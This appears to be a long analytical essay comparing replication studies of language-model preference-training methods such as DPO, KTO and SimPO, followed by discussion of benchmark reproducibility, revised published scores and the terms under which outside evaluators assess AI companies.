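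The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is clearer. The pairwise methods average 20.1% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 15.3%, and every pairwise method scores above every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a random division would put the four best in the pairwise group once in 70 times (p = 0.014), which is the lowest p-value this test can produce. The same complete separation appeared on AlpacaEval 2 and again with Mistral 7B. At 8B it also held on AlpacaEval 2 for the average of each method's three best settings, so it wasn't due to one lucky setting.

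On the Reddit summaries, pairwise and pointwise losses did not differ, perhaps because nearly every method won over 90% of the comparisons and had little room to improve. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the type of loss matters only for tasks of medium difficulty. A pairwise loss stays the same when both answers' scores rise or fall together, but a pointwise loss keeps changing the scores even when the model already ranks the pair correctly, which may use up capacity that the model needs for harder pairs. Small artificial experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

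The study covers only training on fixed sets of pairs, and its chat results depend on GPT models as judges. It also reports each method's best score from a search of at least 24 settings, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high. Every method had the same search, so this should distort the comparisons between them much less.

### Twenty versions of DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested more methods but did not tune them individually. Li wrote one code library for 51 training methods, so that two runs would differ only in the method, and did about 240 training runs for roughly $700 of computing time. In the largest experiment, Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, and tested the models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

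DPO averaged 49.8%. None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better after a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/19 = 0.0026. SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

"Not significantly better" leaves room for useful improvements, however. ORPO averaged 53.9%, a lead of 4.1 points with an uncorrected p-value of 0.013. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points from run to run. For two methods that vary this much, the smallest difference that five runs each would detect 80% of the time is roughly

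$$(3.01 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.27^2}{5}} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

where 3.01 replaces the usual 1.96 because of the stricter threshold. The paper puts the detectable difference at one point, which is far too optimistic. The experiment makes a very large improvement over DPO unlikely, but several of the 19 could be three or four points better. Li's estimate that the choice of loss function is worth about one point therefore seems too low.

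Li also found a bug after the main runs. The software always shuffled the training data with the same random seed, so runs that should have differed produced identical models. Twelve of the 20 versions ended training with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Yet the results table lists a run-to-run spread in accuracy for every version, and the paper does not explain why, which makes its p-values less trustworthy.

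After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO three times each at 1.5B parameters. Their order did not change, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%.

### Rankings that change with the size of the model

Li also compared these five methods on larger and smaller Qwen models. The preference pairs came from self-play, using the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions answered correctly, using corrected runs where they exist.

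| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. If that pattern is general, a company that compares methods on a small model to save money could choose the wrong one for its large model.

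But the reversal depends partly on the scoring rule, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. At 7B, SimPO drops from first to fourth when the same answers are scored under a rule that also accepts other formats. DPO then leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO with 83.1%, KTO with 82.5%, SimPO with 81.0% and SFT with 80.3%.

Answer format also explains the strange results at 3B. The released model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. In the runs before the bug fix, training lowered the lenient score to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO. Much of the apparent gain from 3B to 7B therefore comes from writing answers in the right format.

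Li also trained the 7B models differently from the smaller ones, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. At 3B, DPO scored 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% with full training, while SimPO scored 6.9% with both. Because these results are similar, LoRA is probably not the cause of the reversal, but Li had no fully trained 7B model to check this. Li also did not retrain the 7B models after fixing the bug, so nobody knows how much their scores would vary from run to run. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily fall within that variation.

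The methods hardly differed on problems unlike those used in training. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the 1.5B models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a reinforcement learning method all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a range smaller than the standard error of any one score. On three general reasoning tests, the averages for six methods differed by less than half a point. Li did not test instruction following or chat, so these experiments provide little evidence about either.

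### A very large search with a weak judge

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared seventeen methods in more than 3,500 training runs. They tested each method with 27 combinations of settings: three learning rates, three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and three values of a setting specific to that method. They chose the settings after talking to the methods' inventors. Most of the team worked at Google Research, and Spangher had co-authored one of the tested methods, DRO, which ranked near the middle.

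They trained only Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. For the final test, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

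REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that is much simpler than PPO. The authors list IPO among the consistently best methods, but on the second task it did no better than the SFT model.

With 200 prompts, two independent win rates near 50% must differ by about 14 points for a test to detect the difference 80% of the time. The order of the leading methods is therefore uncertain. The judge was also only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, a model that truly gave the better answer on a share $p$ of the prompts would have a measured win rate of

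$$q = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

and every true difference would shrink to 40% of its size. DPO's 69% would then mean a true win rate of 97.5%, and GRPO's 75% would be above the highest expected score of 70%. Chance might explain GRPO's excess, but a true win rate near 98% for DPO is hard to believe. The mistakes were probably not random. A judge may be right about clear cases and wrong about close ones, which would do little harm. But this judge may also have shared biases with the smaller Gemma reward model that guided the training, and that would favour whichever methods exploited those biases best.

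### What outsiders found about KTO

In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues provide evidence on Contextual AI's claims that KTO matches or exceeds DPO and that it lets a good enough pretrained model skip SFT. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with KTO, DPO and two other methods, each with and without SFT, using the same settings throughout.

| Study | Model and test | KTO | DPO |
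|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, Reddit summaries | 57% | 69% |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, helpfulness and harmlessness | 59% | 69% |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B with SFT, GSM8K | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B with SFT, MT-Bench | 6.65 | 6.75 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B without SFT, GSM8K | 42.2% | 36.0% |
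| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B without SFT, MT-Bench | 6.10 | 4.92 |

Li's results at 1.5B are compatible with the claim that KTO "matches" DPO. KTO's three runs scored from 48.9% to 53.2% and DPO's from 48.2% to 49.6%, so the ranges overlap (p ≈ 0.2). At 7B, DPO led by 3.6 points, which is more than the choice of questions would usually produce (p ≈ 0.015), but the comparison includes only one KTO run.

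The Gemma results count against the quality claim. DPO led KTO by 10 to 12 points on both tasks, and by 10 and 11 points when a smaller judge compared the answers. However, Spangher and colleagues trained DPO online, collecting new preferences as the model changed, and do not say whether KTO had the same advantage. Contextual AI's claim was about ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The table of best settings also leaves out KTO, so readers can't check whether the search found good settings for it.

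The Mistral experiment nearly repeats the most striking one in the KTO paper, with almost the same starting model and the same preference data. In the KTO paper, KTO led DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, apparently on only 200 questions. Saeidi and colleagues used all 1,319 questions and found a lead of 4.1 points (p ≈ 0.02). KTO also led by 4.7 points when they started from an instruction-tuned Mistral. KTO's advantage in mathematics after training on general chat data therefore seems real but much smaller than first reported.

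The same paper's conclusion that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods is too strong. DPO was slightly ahead on MT-Bench after SFT, and a misprint exaggerates KTO's lead in reasoning. The paper's table gives DPO an average of 65.6 on seven reasoning tests, but the seven scores average 68.3, only half a point below KTO's 68.8.

The study of pairwise and pointwise methods did not include KTO, but it did include a close relative. When KTO trains on both answers of a split pair, with equal weights, its total loss is

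$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_w - z_0)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta(r_l - z_0)\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. With $z_0 = 0$, this is the APO-Zero loss plus 1. APO-Zero scored 1.7 points below DPO on Arena-Hard and 1.4 points above it on the Reddit summaries, and neither difference is clear of chance. That is indirect support for "matches", since KTO's $z_0$ is generally not zero.

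The evidence on skipping SFT favours KTO more clearly. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, skipping SFT lowered KTO's score by 0.55 points and DPO's by 1.83. KTO thus needs SFT less than DPO does, and this held on a 7B model, smaller than the 13B and 30B Llama models behind the original claim. The benefit isn't unique to KTO, since CPO, which combines a pairwise loss with imitation of the preferred answer, lost only 0.34 points. On GSM8K, both KTO and DPO did better without SFT. The experiment by Karouzos and colleagues also supports the claim, as KTO without SFT made OLMo safer than DPO did. Li's results can't be used to test it because all the models had already been instruction-tuned.

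None of these studies used customers' approval labels, so none tested whether KTO saves money by learning from them. Li reports that training the 7B model took about 460 minutes with KTO and 360 with DPO. A company would have to weigh that extra computing time against whatever it saved on data.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

SimPO's inventors had no company to promote, but their result has fared similarly. One later comparison comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether a model can learn from pairs of answers that are both fairly weak. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. To check that their finding did not depend on DPO, they repeated the training with SimPO, searching over two dataset sizes, four learning rates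 and four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

| Study | Model and test | SimPO's lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-Base 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | +6.4 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-Base 8B, Arena-Hard | +7.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | +2.5 |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, average of 11 tests | −1.0 |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | −7.7 |
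| Li | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | −10.4 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K, strict scoring | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K, lenient scoring | −4.0 |

The two Arena-Hard results are the closest to a replication. Both teams started from a pretrained 8B Llama model, ran SFT on conversations from UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback. SimPO's lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2.5. The later team searched at least 24 settings for DPO, compared with no more than 12 in the original work, and used a newer version of Llama. Either difference may account for some of the change.

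In the weak-data study, DPO averaged 63.4 and SimPO 62.4. Most of that difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, which SimPO's inventors had used to recommend it. DPO scored 36.1% there and SimPO 28.4%. On the other ten tests, DPO's average lead was only 0.3 points. The setup favors DPO, however, because Geng and colleagues picked this dataset after seeing that it gave the best results with DPO. They add that the developers of Tülu 3 also found SimPO slightly worse than DPO.

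Li's results are least informative about SimPO, because Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. SimPO trains the model to make the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceed the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. This target is between 0.2 and 0.75 under the recommended settings but 5 under Li's, which would require the preferred answer's tokens to be about 148 times ($e^5$) as likely on average. Few pairs of sensible answers could meet that target, so training would keep pushing the probabilities of almost every pair further apart. SimPO's poor scores on the smaller models may be due to these settings rather than the method.

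### Why the studies disagree

The largest disagreement concerns PPO, which beat DPO in every comparison by Xu and colleagues but trailed it by 10 or 11 points in Spangher's tests with Gemma. The two teams tested the methods differently. Spangher's version of DPO used new preferences collected during training, which removes one of PPO's usual advantages. The 27 combinations of settings tried for PPO varied the learning rate, the penalty and the sampling temperature, but included none of the three changes that had fixed PPO's poor results on programming problems, so giving each method an equal number of trials can still miss the settings that matter most to one of them.

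The studies also disagree on whether the form of the loss matters. Scores on Arena-Hard differed by almost five points depending on the loss, but Li found no family of losses that did systematically better on GSM8K. In Li's tests, Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points above DPO, although it belongs to the group that did worse on Arena-Hard. Li trained and tested on one kind of mathematics problem with correct answers, whereas the other team trained on varied chat data and used a judge. Li also used a single configuration for each version, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from how well the settings suited it.

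Differences in training data are the most likely reason for the conflicting KTO results in mathematics. KTO was ahead when Mistral was trained on general chat data, but behind when Qwen 7B was trained on mathematics problems like those in the test. No team trained the same model on both kinds of data, so the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the model.

### The inventors' best reply

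When a method does badly in such a study, its inventors can object that the shared protocol denied it the settings it needs. SimPO's $\beta$ in Li's experiments is a clear example. KTO's inventors could object too, since they recommend a learning rate of 0.000005, while Saeidi and colleagues used a tenth of that for every method and Li used a fifth. KTO might have done better in both studies at its recommended rate.

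A shared protocol can also turn a method into something its inventors did not propose. ORPO in its original form, which has no separate SFT stage, scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT into a separate stage, ORPO scored 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. However, this version no longer saves the user a stage of training.

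The objection that outsiders chose poor settings has limits. Spangher and colleagues consulted the inventors and tried learning rates below and above the one recommended for KTO (0.000001 and 0.00001), and KTO still trailed DPO. An inventor who objects to a setting can also name a better one in advance, and anyone with the code can then test it. If every bad result is blamed on some other setting that nobody tried, no result can disprove the claim that the method is better.

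Sensitivity to settings is also a disadvantage in itself. A company that can afford only one training run should care most about how a method performs at its published defaults, while a laboratory that can afford a hundred should compare the best scores the methods reach after a search. DPO could be the better choice for the company and SimPO for the laboratory, even on the same data.

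## How an outside team repeats a company's result, and who can do it

A full retraining study is the most thorough check on a claim such as Contextual AI's, but few readers could run one, and cheaper checks exist. An outside team can re-score the company's saved answers, generate new answers from the released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), retrain the models from the released code and data, or test the claim on new data with a new judge. The costs below are rough estimates for models of about 7 billion parameters.

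| Level | What the team needs | Cost | Errors it can expose | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score | Saved answers, plus a judge or its saved verdicts | A few dollars | Miscalculation, dependence on one judge | Whether the old or the new judge is right |
| Generate new answers | Weights, prompt format, sampling settings | Tens of dollars | A lucky set of answers, a released model that differs from the tested one | Whether the claim or the test setup is at fault |
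| Retrain | Code, data, training settings | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | A lucky training run, a badly tuned comparison method, an incomplete recipe | Whether the outsiders trained the method well |
| New data and judge | New prompts and labels, preferably human judges | Thousands of dollars or more | A result that holds only for one dataset or judge | Whether the original result was right in its own setting |

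### Re-scoring the saved answers

To repeat the KTO result at this level, a team would ask Contextual AI for the answers and GPT-4 verdicts behind the Mistral-7B win rates, and for the saved GSM8K responses. With the individual verdicts, the team could use McNemar's test to check whether chance can explain KTO's five-point lead. It could also count the GSM8K responses to check whether the test had only 200 questions, and rescore them with a different rule for finding the final answer to see whether KTO's mathematics gain depends on when the models stop writing.

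New verdicts are harder to get, because OpenAI has shut down GPT-4-0613, the original judge. The human verdicts from the KTO paper could help a team choose a replacement. Annotators compared 428 answers from the two models with the dataset's answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them about two thirds of the time. A team with those records could run several candidate judges on the same comparisons and keep the ones that agree with people at least as often. Each agreement rate would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points, so the team could reject a poor judge but couldn't rank two good ones. At least one judge should have downloadable weights, so that the next team can use it too. The team should choose its judges before it sees which method they favour.

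Each judge would then compare KTO's answers directly with DPO's, seeing each pair in both orders. With two judges and about 475 prompts, that makes about 1,900 verdicts, which would cost about $2 at Soumik's estimate of $0.001 per comparison.

If the recalculated win rate differs from the published one, the published number is wrong. If only a new judge disagrees, the result depends on the choice of judge, which is a weaker criticism. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because the check reuses the original answers, which may reflect luck or bad training.

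### Generating new answers

An outside team can do the next check without Contextual AI's help by using the Llama and Pythia models the company released. Even the largest fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics card, because its 30 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The number of prompts depends on what the team wants to show. The published rates on Mistral-7B imply that KTO would win about 55.5% of direct comparisons with DPO. Detecting a lead of that size 80% of the time takes

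$$N = \frac{7.85 \times 0.25}{0.055^2} \approx 650 \text{ prompts}$$

"Matches or exceeds" is a different claim, which requires only that KTO not be meaningfully worse than DPO. If the team decides in advance that a true win rate of 45% or less against DPO counts as worse, KTO would pass with a measured win rate above 48.1%, because the 95% interval with 1,000 prompts is ±3.1 points. Seven model sizes, with and without SFT, give 14 pairs of models. Judging each pair on 1,000 prompts in both orders would take 28,000 verdicts and cost about $28 per judge.

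Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, came close to such a check while promoting a method of their own. They scored the DPO and KTO models that Meng and colleagues had released with the SimPO paper on AlpacaEval 2, using a different configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo judge that agrees with people more often. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | DPO | KTO | DPO's lead |
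|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 18.1% | 12.8% | 5.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 36.1% | 32.9% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | 25.4% | 24.7% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 43.8% | 41.0% | 2.8 |

DPO leads all four times, although only the 5.3-point lead is clearly outside the margin of error for two independent scores. The size of the lead was much less consistent. In the SimPO paper, it had been 7.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct and only about two on Mistral-Base.

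This result is weak evidence for or against Contextual AI's claim, because Meng and colleagues trained KTO at lower learning rates than its inventors recommend. The check also may not rest entirely on new tests. On Arena-Hard, Yoon and colleagues' scores for the DPO and KTO versions of Mistral match those in the SimPO paper to the decimal. Four new tests would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so Yoon and colleagues probably reused the old ones. Anyone counting confirmations has to check for reused scores to avoid counting one measurement twice.

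When an outside team's new answers score much worse than the published ones, the first thing to check is the test setup. The team may have used the wrong prompt format or cut the answers off too early. If the setup is correct, the company may have tested a different model from the one it released, as happened with Llama 4 on Arena.

### Retraining the models

An outside team can retrain with the published settings to see whether they produce the published result, or tune every method to see which is better. Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO with the settings from its original paper. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard shrank from the published 6.2 points to 3.4 on Mistral-Base, from 7.5 to 5.2 on Llama-3-Base, and from 1.2 to zero on Llama-3-Instruct. It stayed at 4.7 on Mistral-Instruct.

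Scores normally drop somewhat in a repeat when the original paper reported the best of many settings. Differences in software could also have lowered them. SimPO may also have been run with less care, since a weaker SimPO made the new method, ConfPO, look better. The results are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and each drop is small enough that chance could account for much of it.

For KTO, the mathematics experiment is the best one to retrain, since GSM8K has an answer key and the loss of the old judge doesn't matter. The team would train Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback with KTO and with DPO, five times each, and test every model on all 1,319 questions. Suppose the scores vary from run to run by 2.27 points, as DPO's did in Li's experiments, and the correlation between the methods' results on the same questions is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then

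$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.27^2}{5} + 1.38^2} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

where 1.38 is the part due to the choice of questions. The 95% interval would be about ±3.9 points. That would easily confirm the 13.5-point lead in the KTO paper, but it would barely distinguish the 4.1-point lead that Saeidi and colleagues found from zero.

If one run takes six hours on a machine with eight A100 cards, and each card costs $2 an hour, the ten runs cost $960. Searching 24 settings for each method would add 48 runs and about $4,600. The search should include the higher learning rate that KTO's inventors recommend.

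If KTO still beat DPO but by less than first reported, luck or some detail of the setup had inflated the original figure, but the claim that KTO "matches or exceeds" DPO would still hold. If KTO lost at the published settings but won after the search, that would suggest the published settings were poor. If it lost even after the search, its inventors could still blame the settings, unless the team had asked them before the first run which settings to try and had tried them all.

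### New data and a new judge

Contextual AI's claim about cost needs an outside test, because nobody has yet compared KTO and DPO using customers' approval labels. A fair test would give each method the same budget. If a comparison of two answers costs $0.50 to collect and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down costs $0.10, then $1,000 buys 2,000 preference pairs for DPO or 10,000 labels for KTO. The team would train a model on each set and have people judge the two models' answers to prompts from a separate source. Training a third model with KTO on the 2,000 pairs, each split into one approved and one rejected answer, would help explain the result. If KTO beat DPO with the labels but not with the split pairs, its advantage would come from cheaper data, as the company implies in its sales argument.

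The judging could easily cost more than the training, because a margin of error of ±3 points takes about 1,100 human verdicts.

If KTO lost on one company's data, the result in the KTO paper could still be correct for OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback. The loss would show a limit of the method, and KTO might win on data from a second company with different customers. Such tests are hard for others to repeat because customer conversations are usually private. A team that wants others to check its result may have to pay volunteers to hold conversations that it can publish.

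### Why multiple-choice scores are easier to repeat

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared companies' scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
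|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5, for example, $z$ = 1.2/2.2 = 0.55 and p ≈ 0.59. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed. The other seven figures are self-reported.

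Epoch AI's test was too weak to support its conclusion that systematic overestimation is rare. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a company would have to exaggerate its score by about 6 to 9 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Six of the seven companies reported higher scores than Epoch found, and across all seven, reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the data are consistent with both honest reporting and a slight upward bias.

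If companies published their models' answers, Epoch could compare results question by question and detect much smaller exaggerations with the same 198 questions. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as they would be if the questions were a random sample. But a company and Epoch both used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects both scores in the same way. The scores can differ by chance only because the model's answers vary between runs, and averaging repeated runs reduces that difference.

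Multiple-choice scores repeat well because a program simply finds the letter in each answer and checks it against a key, with no opponent answers and no judge. A win rate depends partly on the judge. When Yoon and colleagues changed the judge's configuration, the score of the KTO version of Llama-3-Instruct rose from 33.1% to 41.0%. That 7.9-point shift exceeds the largest difference in Epoch's comparison, which was 2.8 points.

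A score can be misleading even if an outside team reproduces it. If a company trained its model on the test questions, Epoch would get the same inflated score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test used in the KTO paper, measures knowledge and reasoning, so reproducing KTO's score on it would not show whether people prefer KTO's answers to DPO's.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the SPAR research programme, found a larger gap. Across 194 matched pairs of company and independent scores, the companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6, and US and Chinese companies did not differ significantly. In SPAR's *How We Built This*, however, Donahue describes a pair of scores only 0.2 points apart as typical of the average bias, which contradicts the 5.0-point average. Donahue used language models to match the scores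 and to judge whether the test methods were comparable when the records were incomplete. Donahue also listed 27 problems with the study's methods.

Even if the 5.0 is correct, it doesn't necessarily reflect dishonesty. Companies tend to test their models under the most favourable conditions, while independent testers usually test every model under the same conditions.

### How the test setup moves a score

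Even a simple benchmark can be run in several ways. In its newsletter, Epoch AI describes four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, which use different instructions and default sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Varying the instructions and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, gave average scores from 74% to 80%. Those differences were not statistically significant, because the benchmark has so few questions, but a company free to choose its setup could raise its score by up to six points.

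The setup matters more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. An agent needs a scaffold, or harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those could have scored between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set.

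The service that runs the model can also distort a score. Epoch AI tested the same models through different providers and found that some answers were cut off or empty and some requests failed because of usage limits. One provider did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, and a careless evaluator could do the same without noticing.

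A team checking KTO can download the weights and run them itself instead of using a provider, but it still has to choose a prompt format and a maximum answer length. These choices can favour one method even when the team uses the same settings for every method. DPO models trained without SFT tend to ramble, so a low length limit would cut off some of the rambling and make DPO look better, at least if the judge does not penalise unfinished answers.

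The largest effects appear on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November 2026 on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. The higher scores show what the models can do with suitable tools, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing them with other companies' models.

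Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Several scores on the page changed within hours, and some changed back by the next day.

| Measure | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
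| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6 because Fable 5.1's reported score changed. Other revisions helped Anthropic, whose two models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that the changes were corrections and that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run. That is plausible for many of the changes, but the halving and doubling of the hallucination rate is hard to check because OpenAI's technical report on the model does not give the number of test items.

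Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, suggested to Forlini that companies state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Until they do, an outside team has to save a dated copy of the announcement before starting, or it may check a number the company no longer reports.

### Who pays the evaluator

An outside team that repeats a company's result may depend on that company. Epoch AI, for example, developed the FrontierMath test with money from OpenAI but disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, and many of the academics who wrote questions had not known, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch later published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had implied, so the funding evidently did not stop it from reporting an unwelcome result. But readers could not take the funding into account until Epoch disclosed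 it.

Companies have since begun to give outside evaluators access to their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from the leading AI companies or their employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

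An evaluator's ties to a company can be social as well as financial. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The last point seems the most serious, because an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be lenient even if it has no social ties to the company.

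### What the evaluator may see and publish

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell well short of that promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

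The assessors published fairly detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment and that OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on any request for more access. The pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and the agreement forbids publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

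Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept a right to redact them. The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), show how much that right can matter. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed what it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it, whereas anyone can recalculate a win rate from published verdicts.

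### Who checks a training method

These programmes examine particular models and how their developers train and monitor them. METR, for example, plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four assessors is comparing training methods to see which gives better answers. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations run every benchmark reported in a model release, but even that would not be enough to check a claim like "KTO matches or exceeds DPO", which requires new training runs.

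Outsiders can check KTO without permission because Contextual AI published the code and models, and the main datasets are public. No company can redact the result or withdraw access halfway through. But outsiders have little reason to do the work, since a careful repetition costs money and may only confirm what people already believe. So researchers who retrain a method often do it because they need a baseline for their own.

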